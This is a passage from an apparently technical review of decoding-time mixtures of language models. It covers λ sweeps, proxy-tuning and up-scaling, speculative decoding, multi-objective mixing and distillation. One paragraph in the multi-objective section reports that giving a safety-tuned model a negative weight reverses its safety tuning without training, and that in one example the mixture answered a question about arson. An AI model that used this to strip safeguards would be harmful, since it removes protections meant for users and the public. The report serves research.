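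None of these experiments compares a mixture with a model retrained at the matching coefficient, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Liu and colleagues' comparison on a current language model. *Adding Alignment Control* doesn't make the comparison either, but it contains the numbers for a rough check. For Llama 3.1-8B with one added layer, the paper lists β = 0.005, so λ = 0.5 should correspond to β = 0.01. The mixture scored 14.0 on Arena-Hard, while a model trained at β = 0.01 scored 25.4. For Llama 3.2-3B, the corresponding scores were 6.9 and 10.4.

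The listed coefficient may be a misprint for 0.0005, because 0.005 is not among the search values given in the paper. But then the matching coefficient would be 0.001, and the models trained with it scored 23.2 and 10.3, also well above the mixtures. Differences in learning rate may explain part of the gap. Still, halving λ weakened the tuning much more than doubling β did here. This can happen with DPO when the size of the learned change depends more on the length of training than on β.

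### Image generators

The most detailed comparison with retrained models comes from image generation. *DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, ICLR 2026) applies the method to diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step. Manujith and colleagues describe the method as a way to avoid repeated training runs.

At each step, a diffusion model predicts a normal distribution for the next, slightly cleaner image. If the base and tuned models predict means μ₁ and μ₂ with the same variance, their geometric mixture is also normal, with that variance and a mean of

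(1 − λ)μ₁ + λμ₂

This is the counterpart of mixing logits, and normalizing at every step causes the same kind of error.

Manujith and colleagues warn that λ above 1 can make the mixture's variance invalid. That can happen only when the two models' variances differ, and the paper's set-up makes them equal. Errors at large λ in these experiments therefore probably come from the step-by-step approximation and from amplified training errors.

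They tuned Stable Diffusion XL with a version of DPO at six coefficients from 500 to 10,000, then used each model in turn to imitate the other five. Three automatic scorers rated images for 500 prompts. PickScore and HPS estimate human preference, and CLIP measures how well an image matches its prompt. The average differences from the retrained models, as a percentage of the average score, were:

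| Scorer | λ up to 1 | λ above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.15% | 2.13% |
| HPS | 0.26% | 1.39% |
| CLIP | 0.43% | 1.34% |

Interpolation was clearly more accurate than extrapolation. But the percentages make the agreement look better than it is, because the scores barely change with β in the first place. These are the results when the model trained at β = 2,000 imitates the others:

| Target β | λ | PickScore, retrained | PickScore, mixture | HPS, retrained | HPS, mixture |
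|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 | 0.2273 | 0.2243 | 0.2869 | 0.2852 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.2314 | 0.2296 | 0.2919 | 0.2918 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.2313 | 0.2313 | 0.2921 | 0.2921 |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 0.2311 | 0.2312 | 0.2916 | 0.2911 |
| 8,000 | 0.25 | 0.2312 | 0.2309 | 0.2910 | 0.2902 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.2308 | 0.2305 | 0.2903 | 0.2897 |

A simple baseline is to assume that changing β has no effect. For the three targets above 2,000, this baseline predicts PickScore about as well as the mixture does, but the mixture's average error on HPS is only a little over half the baseline's. Below 2,000, the mixture correctly predicts that quality drops at β = 500, which the baseline misses. However, the mixture also wrongly predicts a drop in PickScore at β = 1,000, where the retrained model scored slightly higher than the original.

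Manujith and colleagues also tried to repair models trained with too small a β, which had learned to produce garish colours and contrast. They compared 1,000 images from each model with images from the model trained at β = 2,000, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when two sets of images have more similar features. Mixing reduced the distance from 73.0 to 50.7 for the model trained at β = 250 and from 61.6 to 47.1 for β = 500, but only from 50.0 to 48.4 for β = 750.

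The remaining FID of about 50 is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report the FID between two batches of images from the same model, which would also be above zero, especially with so few images. The paper does acknowledge that the mixture and the retrained model can produce visibly different images even when their scores are nearly the same.

Training one of these models took about 336 processor-hours, so sweeping over five coefficients with one trained model instead of five would save 80% of the processor time for training. Starting from a small β and interpolating back towards the base model also worked fairly well. This suggests training with a β at the low end of the plausible range, so that most of the sweep uses λ below 1.

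### What matching scores can show

The language experiments with retrained models used two T5 models with under a billion parameters and one 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. They support using λ to narrow down a range of coefficients for similar models. They provide little evidence about large reasoning models, which often write thousands of tokens per response, so errors from token-level sampling can accumulate much more.

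Even for the models tested, the mixture and the retrained model could have matching scores but different output distributions. Estimating the KL divergence between them would be a more direct test, but none of these papers reports it.

To interpret the result, we would also need to measure the divergence between two models retrained at the same β, because training is inexact. For example, *A Comedy of Estimators* reports that when Qwen3-4B was trained to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, with the coefficient fixed at 0.1, two ways of estimating or applying the penalty tended to hurt test performance. A mismatch between a mixture and a retrained model may therefore come from errors in the retrained model.

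### A checklist for a sweep

1. Train at the smallest β that still gives coherent text. Too small a β can damage the model, and interpolation reduces that damage without reliably removing it.

2. Start with λ = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5 and 2, then add values around the best one. The scores at 0 and 1 should match those of the two original models. If they don't, look for a bug, such as different prompt formats. If each evaluation is expensive, Bayesian optimization can choose the next λ from the results so far, as Manujith and colleagues did in a demonstration.

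3. Keep some prompts for a final test. If six settings are equally good and each win rate comes from 1,000 independent comparisons, the best will look about two percentage points better than it is, purely by chance. Include long conversations if users will have them.

4. Record the training reward, a quality score that training did not use, and tests of abilities that tuning may have damaged, such as mathematics. Below λ = 1, check refusals as well. Above it, check for broken words, repetition and text copied from the prompt.

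5. Measure the KL divergence from the base model at each λ. At every step of a response from the mixture, compute the divergence between the mixed and base next-token probabilities over the whole vocabulary, then add up the steps and average over responses. Also measure the divergence in the other direction, using responses from the base model, to detect answers that the mixture has stopped giving. Suppose the base model gives four answers equally often and the mixture gives one of them 99.7% of the time and the others 0.1% each. The divergence of the mixture from the base is only 1.36, but in the other direction it is 3.80. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on stabilizing reinforcement learning, tracks both directions for this reason.

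6. Stop increasing λ when the text starts to break, or when the training reward falls by more than the noise. The exact mixture's reward would never fall as λ increases, so a fall means that sampling or training errors have taken over. If the quality score falls while the training reward keeps rising, the likelier cause is over-optimization, which retraining at that coefficient would probably reproduce.

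7. Before relying on any λ above 1 as a guide to training, retrain at one of the corresponding coefficients and compare the scores. If they disagree by more than the noise, limit the sweep to λ between 0 and 1, or choose the mixture on its own measured performance and stop treating β/λ as its KL coefficient.

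## Applying a small model's tuning to a large base model

Sweeping λ requires a tuned model of the size we want to use, and with very large models we may have only the pretrained checkpoint. Emulated fine-tuning, the method that Mitchell and colleagues introduced, takes the effect of tuning from a smaller pair of models instead. It multiplies the large base model's probabilities by the ratio of a small tuned model's probabilities to those of its own small base, and then normalizes:

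π_up ∝ π_large base · π_small tuned / π_small base

The method adds the small tuned model's logits to the large base model's and subtracts the small base model's. Mitchell and colleagues call this up-scaling.

### An example with one token

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. He was born in Paris in 1955. Suppose the models give these probabilities for the next token:

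| | "1955" | "Paris" | "Beijing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small base | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Small tuned | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Ratio of tuned to base | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Large base | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Large base × ratio | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

Tuning has taught the small model to answer with a place rather than a year, but the small model still prefers the wrong city. The large base model strongly prefers Paris to Beijing but gives the year half the time. Their product picks Paris 81% of the time. (The products already sum to 1 here, so there is nothing to normalize.)

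The example works because tuning raised the probabilities of both cities by the same factor. If it had also made Beijing more likely relative to Paris, that error would have carried over to the up-scaled model.

### What is exact and what is assumed

At the level of whole responses, the product is exactly optimal for the small pair's implied reward, with the large base model as the reference. This follows from the formula for π* with a different reference model, and *Portable Reward Tuning* (2025) describes emulated fine-tuning in the same way. But it is a conjecture that tuning the large model would have given it the same implied reward.

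The conjecture holds in an ideal case where a developer trains both models on the same reward with the same β, each with its own base as the reference, and both reach the optimum. Both log ratios then equal r/β plus a constant for each prompt, so the product is exactly the large tuned model.

With supervised fine-tuning, the conjecture fails even when training is perfect. Both tuned models would then match the distribution of the demonstrations, p_demo, whatever their size. The up-scaled model would instead be proportional to

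p_demo · π_large base / π_small base

Suppose the small base model answers correctly 50% of the time, the large base model 80%, and the demonstrations are correct 90% of the time. Tuning the small model to match the demonstrations multiplies its odds of a correct answer by 9. Applying the same factor to the large base model raises its odds from 4 to 36, which is 97% accuracy, while tuning it directly would give 90%. The higher accuracy is desirable, but the method also exceeds the demonstrations' rate of any other feature that is more common in the large base model's text than in the small one's, such as long answers.

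Sampling token by token adds another error. This error disappears at λ = 1 in a same-size mixture but remains in an up-scaled model, because the ratio reflects how well the small models can continue from each token, and a small model may be unable to complete a continuation that a large one could.

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, β is 0.5, and the next token starts either an elegant method or a routine one. The small base model succeeds 5% of the time with the elegant method and 30% with the routine one, while the large base model succeeds 60% and 50% of the time. Optimal tuning would multiply the small model's odds of choosing the routine method by 2.2, and the large model's odds of choosing the elegant method by 1.15. Up-scaling applies the small model's factor to the large model, which makes the large model less likely to choose the method that works better for it.

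### The weight on the ratio

The original method has no adjustable weight, because the exponent on the ratio is always 1. Up-scaling alone therefore changes the reference model and leaves the KL coefficient at β. To change the coefficient to β/λ, we have to raise the ratio to the power λ:

π_large base · (π_small tuned / π_small base)^λ

If the large base and the small base are the same model, this is the ordinary geometric mixture. In the example above, λ = 0.5 gives probabilities of 0.25 for "1955", 0.675 for "Paris" and 0.075 for "Beijing", while λ = 2 gives 0.01, 0.89 and 0.10. Paris stays nine times as likely as Beijing at any λ, because that ratio comes entirely from the large base.

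Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) use the same formula in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* and call it proxy-tuning. They varied λ from 0.2 to 2 on TruthfulQA with Llama 2 models. The share of truthful answers kept rising with λ, but the share of informative answers peaked at λ = 0.4, perhaps because stronger tuning makes the model decline to answer more often. They had no large models trained at the matching coefficients, so the test shows that λ adjusts the strength of tuning smoothly but doesn't show that β/λ predicts the result of retraining.

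### Scaling pretraining and tuning separately

Mitchell and colleagues mainly wanted to know which abilities come from large-scale pretraining and which from large-scale tuning. So they also tried the reverse combination, down-scaling, which applies a large pair's ratio to a small base model. This has little practical use, since anyone who can run the large tuned model could sample from it directly.

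They used three families of models:

| Family | Small base | Large base | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 7B | 65B | Vicuna 7B and 33B |
| Llama 2 | 7B | 70B | Llama-2-chat 7B and 70B |
| Falcon | 7B | 180B | Falcon instruct/chat 7B and 180B |

There was no Vicuna at the largest size, so the large tuned model for Llama 1 is only half the size of the large base model. For each family, the evaluation used responses to 256 prompts from a dataset of conversations with an assistant and 256 from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each response and measured helpfulness by estimating the probability that an extremely critical user would be completely satisfied.

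Scores were scaled so that the small tuned model got 0 and the large tuned model got 1. Averaged over the model families and datasets, up-scaling closed nearly 70% of the gap in factuality, with a smaller gain in helpfulness. Down-scaling mainly improved helpfulness. This suggests that most of the large tuned model's factual advantage was already in its base model.

GPT-4's error counts are only a rough measure of factuality. Mitchell and colleagues asked crowdworkers to check 100 responses from a model, about half of which contained at least one error according to GPT-4. Their judgments of whether a response contained an error matched GPT-4's only 61% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. Mitchell and colleagues then checked 30 of the disagreements themselves and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. If GPT-4 and the crowdworkers were right whenever they agreed, GPT-4 was right about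 91% of the time and the crowdworkers about 70%. That assumption is generous, and the check didn't cover helpfulness.

### How much of the gap does proxy-tuning close?

Liu, Han and colleagues took the ratio of Llama-2-chat 7B to Llama 2 7B and applied it to the 13B and 70B base models. On standard benchmarks, this closed an average of 91.1% of the gap between the 13B base model and its chat version, and 88.1% of the gap at 70B.

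These figures make the method look more powerful than it is, because the untuned models mostly fail to follow the instructions at all. The small chat model on its own closes about 76% of the gap at 70B by the same measure. For someone who already has the small chat model, the useful comparison is how far up-scaling moves from that model towards the large chat model. The table shows both measures for the 70B model:

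| Test | 70B base | 7B chat | Proxy-tuned 70B | 70B chat | Gap closed from 70B base | Gap closed from 7B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, win rate | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% | 70% |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% | 31% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA, open answers | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% | – |
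| ToxiGen, toxic responses | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% | – |

(The last column is empty where the large chat model is no better than the small one.)

Proxy-tuning comes close to the directly tuned chat model on open-ended instructions but falls far short of it in mathematics. On TruthfulQA's open questions, 92.3% of the proxy-tuned model's answers were true, compared with 85.8% of the chat model's. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that direct tuning may damage knowledge that proxy-tuning preserves.

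Tuning the 7B model for a single task gave better results. On trivia questions, the 7B task model scored 55.8, the proxy-tuned 70B model 62.7 and a directly tuned 70B model 63.1, so up-scaling captured almost all the benefit of the larger size. On GSM8K, the same three models scored 40.6, 53.9 and 67.9, so it captured about half. This fits Mitchell and colleagues' finding that the large base model's factual knowledge carries over well.

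Programming was the least successful case. The small tuned model was CodeLlama-7B-Python, which its developers made by training Llama 2 further on large amounts of code. Each column below is a programming benchmark, scored by the percentage of problems for which at least one of ten attempts passed the tests:

| Model | CodexEval | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B-Python alone | 68.9 | 53.6 |
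| Proxy-tuned 13B | 65.7 | 42.8 |
| Proxy-tuned 70B | 70.7 | 50.6 |
| Directly tuned 70B | 89.2 | 67.6 |

In three of the four comparisons, the small tuned model alone did better than the up-scaled one. The product is also equal to the small tuned model multiplied by the ratio of the large base to the small base. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that this ratio, which reflects general pretraining, adds little to a model that has already specialized in code.

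The method needs the large model's probabilities but not its parameters, so it can work with some proprietary models. Liu, Han and colleagues tested it on GPT-3.5 with multiple-choice questions about recent news, because OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. A 7B model trained on relevant articles scored 37.2% on its own, but applying the ratio of its probabilities to those of its base model raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%.

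Working in bytes again removes the need for a shared vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) applies the ratio from a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models to Llama-3.1-8B this way, and reports that the combination consistently beat both the Llama base model and the small tuned model.

### Reasoning models

Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing the conjecture itself in *RAST*. They hypothesize that reinforcement learning changes output probabilities in largely the same way at every model size. They used Qwen2.5 models that another team had trained at several sizes with the same type of reinforcement learning, so they could compare each up-scaled model with a large model that had received that training.

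On six mathematics benchmarks, the 32B base model scored 45.3 on average and the 32B tuned model 58.8. Applying the ratio from smaller pairs gave these averages:

| Small pair | Small tuned model alone | Up-scaled 32B | Gap closed from 32B base | Gap closed from small tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 50.9 | 53.7 | 63% | 35% |
| 14B | 53.5 | 56.2 | 85% | 51% |

Ouyang and colleagues calculate the gap closed from the 32B base by averaging the percentages for the six benchmarks, while the last column uses the average scores. As with proxy-tuning, up-scaling beats both of the models it combines, but the small tuned model alone provides much of the improvement over the large base. Up-scaling fell furthest short of direct training on AIME 2024, a difficult competition, where the 14B pair raised the score from 3.3 to 18.3 but direct training reached 27.6.

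A 1.5B pair raised the average to only 49.3. The prompt format didn't match the one used to train the small model, which may explain part of the difference. But the 7B pair also closed more of the gap for a 14B base than for a 32B one (84% against 63%). Ouyang and colleagues suggest that a large difference in ability can hinder the transfer. Pairs whose log ratios had higher cosine similarity also tended to transfer better.

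They also checked how often the base model's most likely next token matched the one in solutions written by the tuned 32B model. It matched 95.2% of the time, and the up-scaled model's matched 96.4%. Up-scaling therefore removed only about a quarter of the disagreements, so it can recover most of the improvement in scores without closely reproducing the tuned model's choices. Many disagreements were at words that begin a check or a change of approach, where a single token can affect the rest of the solution.

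The main experiments used λ = 1. In a sweep on one benchmark, accuracy peaked at λ = 0.5 and stayed reasonably good from 0.3 to 1.5.

Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, tried a much larger difference in size. They used a 1.5B model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and applied its ratio to Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek had also tuned a 32B model on such solutions, which gives a target for comparison:

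| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (code) | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B base | 14.6 | 8.3 | 36.9 | 48.3 | 35.0 |
| 1.5B tuned | 16.2 | 18.8 | 28.9 | 36.2 | 33.1 |
| Up-scaled 32B | 22.5 | 19.2 | 41.8 | 54.1 | 42.5 |
| 32B tuned | 45.8 | 35.0 | 55.6 | 75.4 | 60.2 |

The average was 21.5% higher than the base model's, but this closed only 30% of the gap to the 32B tuned model. On AIME 2025, the up-scaled model was barely better than the 1.5B model alone. Every model had a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer, which may have cut off some long solutions.

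The up-scaled model backtracked and checked its work much more often than the base model, so the style of reasoning transferred more completely than the accuracy. Zhang and colleagues describe solutions in which the up-scaled model failed to recover from a wrong assumption or was misled by contradictions it had invented. *ProxyThinker* (2025), which applies the same method to models that process images and text, reports that a small model's reflection can be shallow, mostly restating the answer options. In its example, the large model reflected more effectively with the small model's ratio and chose the right answer.

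Zhang and colleagues also applied the effect of reinforcement learning on a 1.5B model to a 32B model that could already reason. The training had raised the 1.5B model's AIME 2024 score from 16.2 to 30.0. Applying the smaller model's ratio to the 32B model raised its score only from 45.8 to 47.5. With eight attempts at each of the 30 problems, this is four more correct answers out of 240. The 32B model's AIME 2025 score rose from 35.0 to 37.9.

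To make the small model a better guide, they trained it further with DPO on 10,000 pairs of solutions to problems that only one of the two models had solved. Each pair contained one solution from each model, and the small model learned to prefer the correct one. This helped in mathematics but lowered the programming score from 54.1 to 52.4, probably because all the pairs were about mathematics. It also makes the method less convenient, since the developer now has to tune the small model for a particular large one.

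### Extreme ratios on rare tokens

Up-scaling also multiplies by ratios of tiny probabilities, and these ratios can be huge but mostly noise. This problem appeared in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), which used the difference between two base models' log-probabilities as an implied reward. Some of the largest differences were for junk tokens that neither model would produce. The paper therefore multiplies each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which brings the scores of such tokens close to zero. This weighting is useful for finding out what tuning changed, but sampling from the weighted scores would no longer give the optimum for the implied reward.

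In an up-scaled model, the large base model often keeps a high ratio from making a rare token likely. If it gives the token a probability of one in a billion, multiplying by a ratio of 1,000 still leaves the token extremely unlikely. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* similarly reports that its method, which adds a fixed correction to each token's logit, learned some spurious corrections for rare tokens, but that these often had no effect in practice. The danger is greater when the large base model gives the token a modest probability, such as 0.0001, which a ratio of 1,000 turns into a weight of 0.1.

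Noise in the ratio can also suppress a correct answer. Suppose the large base model gives the right name a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4. The small base model has hardly any information about the right name and gives it a probability of one in a million, which tuning happens to lower to one in five million. If tuning doesn't change the small model's probability for the wrong name, the up-scaled model gives the right name a probability of only 0.23.

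Mitchell and colleagues tried to control extreme values by applying a top-p filter to the small tuned model. For tokens that passed, they used the normal product. For the rest, they ignored both base models and kept the small tuned model's probability. The results for Llama 2 were:

| Filter | Factual errors per response | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | 66.8 |
| p = 0.95 | 0.289 | 67.0 |
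| p = 0.9 | 0.352 | 67.2 |
| p = 0.8 | 0.348 | 67.0 |

The paper describes these as mild improvements, but two of the three filters increased the number of errors. The decrease at p = 0.95 would be about three errors over 256 responses, which could easily be chance. A strict filter can also discard the knowledge that up-scaling is supposed to add. In the example of the two names, the right name would fail the filter and keep a probability of one in five million. A filter could instead ignore the small pair's ratio wherever both small models give a token a negligible probability, which would keep the large base model's preference. Mitchell and colleagues didn't test this.

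### Speculative decoding

Up-scaling runs the large model and both small models once for every token. With a 70B model and two 7B models, that is 84 billion parameters in total, 20% more than the large model alone. In Zhang and colleagues' test with a 32B model, running the three models one after another reduced speed by 25%, from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens per second.

Speculative decoding can more than make up for this, since the small tuned model usually agrees with the up-scaled one. Mitchell and colleagues used it as follows:

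1. The small tuned model writes a block of several tokens.
2. The large base and the small base each process the whole block in a single run.
3. The program computes the up-scaled probabilities at every position and draws a token from them, using the same random seed that the small model used there.
4. It keeps the block up to the first disagreement and continues from that point.

Speculative decoding produces samples identical to those from ordinary up-scaling. With Llama 2 and blocks of eight tokens, it raised the speed from 6.0 to 13.8 tokens per second on the assistant prompts and from 6.1 to 15.1 on ELI5, about 2.5 times as fast. Blocks of 16 were slower because a disagreement early in a block wastes all the tokens after it. The 70B chat model without speculative decoding generated 9.3 tokens per second on ELI5.

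Speculative decoding speeds up a mixture less when the two models are the same size. The tuned model can draft tokens and the base model can check them in blocks, but the tuned model still has to run once for every token. The mixture is then at best about as fast as the tuned model alone, unless a third, smaller model drafts the tokens.

### Mixing several implied rewards

The same arithmetic can combine two kinds of tuning. Mitchell and colleagues used DPO to tune one copy of Llama 2 7B to be helpful and another to be harmless. They then weighted the two implied rewards by w and 1 − w:

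π_base · (π_helpful/π_base)^w · (π_harmless/π_base)^(1−w)

As w increased, the responses became more helpful but also more often harmful. Replacing the first factor with the 70B base model gave a better trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, again without more training. Here w sets the balance between the rewards. To change the KL coefficient as well, we multiply both exponents by λ.

If the first factor is the same base model as in the ratios, it cancels, which leaves π_helpful^w · π_harmless^(1−w). This is a geometric mixture of the two tuned models, so it favours responses to which both give fairly high probability. Suppose β = 1 and the base model is equally likely to answer a risky question fully, answer with precautions, or refuse. The helpfulness rewards for these responses are 2, 1.5 and 0, and the harmlessness rewards are 0, 1.5 and 2. Each tuned model answers with precautions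 35% of the time, but the mixture at w = 0.5 does so 45% of the time.

The mixture is optimal for w · r_helpful + (1 − w) · r_harmless only if both models are optimal at the same β with the same reference. Equal weights give more influence to a reward with a smaller β or a larger scale.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, extend the method to any number of rewards and to some penalties other than KL divergence. They used PPO to tune three copies of Llama 2 7B, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights, mixing the three models gave an overall reward 12.8% higher than averaging their parameters into a single model. A model retrained on the combined reward was still better at balancing harmlessness and humour. On a summarization task, the mixture generally did better than both parameter averaging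 and retraining.

In these comparisons, Shi and colleagues could not measure the method's KL divergence from the reference model, because the method always picks the most likely token and so doesn't define a distribution to sample from. A higher reward could therefore come partly from moving further from the reference. They also prove a bound on how much performance is lost when the tuned models are not quite optimal. But the bound depends on the largest error in log-probability over all possible responses, and that error can be very large for rare responses.

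They also combined models of different sizes: a 7B model tuned for code and two 13B models tuned for chat.

| Weights (code, safety, general chat) | General reasoning | School mathematics | Code | Toxic responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code model alone | 49.1 | 33 | 41.7 | 5% |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 53.0 | 44 | 45.1 | 0.6% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 55.7 | 48.5 | 22.0 | 0.01% |

With most of the weight on the code model, the mixture did better than the code model in every column. With equal weights, its code score was lower than that of any of the three models, the worst of which scored 26.2. Because the pretrained models differ in size, they don't cancel here. The mixture is optimal relative to a geometric mixture of the three pretrained models, so changing the weights changes both the reference model and the reward.

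Weights can also be negative, provided they sum to 1. Shi and colleagues tuned one model on judgments of which of two answers was better and another on judgments of which was safer. They gave the first a weight of 5 and the second −4. The mixture's harmlessness score was −14.88, down from −8.26 for the first model alone, and in one example the mixture answered a question about arson. Releasing a safety-tuned model together with a comparable model that lacks this tuning therefore also lets users reverse the tuning without any training.

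## Training one model to match the mixture

Sampling from a mixture requires running at least two models for every token. A developer who has chosen a mixing weight can avoid this by building a single model that behaves like the mixture, either by combining the two models' parameters or training a model to imitate the mixture.

### Mixing parameters instead of logits

The cheapest method is to average the parameters θ of the two models:

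θ = (1 − λ)θ_base + λθ_tuned

This gives one model of the usual size and takes no training, but both models must have the same architecture.

Mixing the two models' parameters would match the token-level mixture exactly if logits were a linear function of parameters, but they aren't, because a network multiplies the parameters of successive layers together. Suppose a network has only two parameters, a and b, and the gap between two tokens' logits is a · b. If both parameters are 1 in the base model and 2 in the tuned one, the gaps are 1 and 4. At λ = 0.5, mixing logits gives a gap of 2.5, while mixing parameters gives 1.5 · 1.5 = 2.25. At λ = 2, mixing logits gives 7 and mixing parameters gives 9. When tuning changes the parameters only a little, the difference between the two methods is about λ(λ − 1)/2 times the curvature of the logits along the line from one model to the other. The difference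 at λ = 2 is therefore about eight times as large as at λ = 0.5.

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on MT-Bench and found that mixing parameters works, but not as well as mixing logits. Shi and colleagues found the same when they compared the methods.

ExPO, a method from Zheng and colleagues (2025), extrapolates past the tuned model by adding α(θ_tuned − θ_base) to the tuned model's parameters, so λ is 1 + α. In *Learning beyond Teacher*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ExPO on two copies of Qwen3-4B that they had trained with reinforcement learning, one for mathematics and one for programming. With α set to 0.25 or 0.5, the extrapolated models were no better than the tuned ones, scoring 45.8 compared with 46.0 in mathematics and 61.0 compared with 61.2 in programming.

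They also used ExPO to merge the two copies, averaging their parameters before extrapolating. The average keeps half of each copy's change from the base model, and these values of α raise that share to 62.5% or 75%. The merged model scored 45.0 in mathematics, a point below the mathematics copy, and 62.6 in programming, 1.4 points above the programming copy.

### Using the mixture as a teacher

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the probabilities of another, the teacher. Zhu and colleagues use the token-level mixture as the teacher. The student starts as the base model, and at every position in a training text the loss is

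KL( π_student(·|x, y_<t) ‖ π_mixture(·|x, y_<t) )

A student that brought this loss to zero would reproduce the token-level mixture, including its difference from the sequence-level one.

Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model that writes very long solutions, as the base model. The tuned model was DeepScaleR-1.5B, which another team had made from the base model with 3,800 processor-hours of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. DeepScaleR is more accurate and writes shorter solutions. Zhu and colleagues trained each student for only 200 steps of 16 examples, on existing solutions of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens.

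| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30.0 | 19.6 | 80.2 | – |
| Student, λ = 0.5 | 38.3 | 28.8 | 83.7 | 17.4% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.5 | 30.4 | 85.2 | 33.9% |
| Student, λ = 1.5 | 41.3 | 30.8 | 85.2 | 37.5% |
| Student, λ = 2 | 37.5 | 28.3 | 85.0 | 42.1% |
| Student, λ = 5 | 31.3 | 27.5 | 84.0 | 47.8% |
| Student, λ = 10 | 29.6 | 25.0 | 81.6 | 50.8% |
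| Second round, λ = 2 | 29.2 | 25.0 | 81.4 | 54.6% |
| Third round, λ = 2 | 14.6 | 15.4 | 75.9 | 60.5% |

The student at λ = 1.5 used fewer tokens than DeepScaleR and scored at least as well on all three tests. The gain on AIME 2024 is nine more correct answers out of 240, so it could be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues don't report a student at λ = 1, so their results don't separate the effect of extrapolation from that of distillation.

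The paper's headline result, a 54.63% cut in tokens "without any performance degradation", comes from a second round, in which Zhu and colleagues mixed the base model with the λ = 2 student and trained another student on that mixture. The claim of no degradation is fair relative to the base model, since the new student was slightly worse on AIME 2024 and better on the other two tests. But it scored 8.3, 5.4 and 3.9 points lower than DeepScaleR on the three tests.

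If each student matched its teacher exactly, two rounds at λ = 2 would be equivalent to one round at λ = 4, and three rounds would be equivalent to one at λ = 8. In practice, the second round shortened responses more than a single round at λ = 10 did, and the third did much more damage. Extra rounds therefore changed something other than λ, perhaps because each one amplified the errors of the round before.

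### One model with an adjustable λ

Distillation fixes λ during training. To keep λ adjustable while storing only one model, Zhu and colleagues add the extra layer whose chat scores appeared in the sweeps above, and mix the logits computed with and without it. The layer starts as a copy of the model's bottom layer with its output projections set to zero. Because a layer adds its output to its input, the copy at first passes its input through unchanged. It can be trained with SFT or the distillation loss as well as DPO.

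The paths with and without the extra layer both go through all the other layers. Merging them before the logits would save computation, but Zhu and colleagues found that this often made the model repeat strings such as "!!!!!".

The layer worked better at the bottom of the network than at the top. Llama 3.1-8B scored 24.8 on Arena-Hard when only the bottom layer was trained with DPO, compared with 8.2 when only the top layer was trained. Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.1 when the layer started out changing nothing, compared with 36.1 when it started from random values.

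For Qwen2.5-7B, the extra layer has 222 million parameters, and training it took 50 minutes, compared with 3 hours and 35 minutes for the whole model. The method does not need a second copy of the parameters, but it still does the second computation, so generation is slower than with one ordinary model. The two paths also need separate caches of intermediate results, which doubles the cache memory and reduces throughput.

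### Distillation as reward maximization

Zhu and colleagues train on text that other models wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses instead, and the teacher supplies probabilities for the tokens in them. The student then learns from the situations its own choices lead to, including its mistakes. Yang and colleagues show that on-policy distillation is a special case of KL-regularized reward training.

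On-policy distillation minimizes KL(π‖π_T), where π is the student and π_T the teacher. This is the same as maximizing

E[ log π_T(y|x) − log π(y|x) ]

where the average runs over the student's own responses. Now take any third model π_ref, and subtract and add its log-probability. The value doesn't change, but we can regroup the terms:

E[ log( π_T(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] − E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

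The second average is KL(π‖π_ref). The expression is therefore the KL-regularized objective with a reward of log(π_T/π_ref) and β = 1. Ordinary distillation has the same objective for any π_ref, because π_ref cancels.

Yang and colleagues then multiply the reward by λ:

λ · E[ log( π_T(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] − KL(π‖π_ref)

The formula for the optimum tells us to multiply π_ref by the exponential of the reward, which is (π_T/π_ref)^λ. The best student is therefore proportional to

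π_ref(y|x)^(1−λ) · π_T(y|x)^λ

This target is the geometric mixture of the reference and the teacher. At λ = 1 it equals the teacher. When λ is above 1, which Yang and colleagues call ExOPD, the target extrapolates past the teacher, away from the reference.

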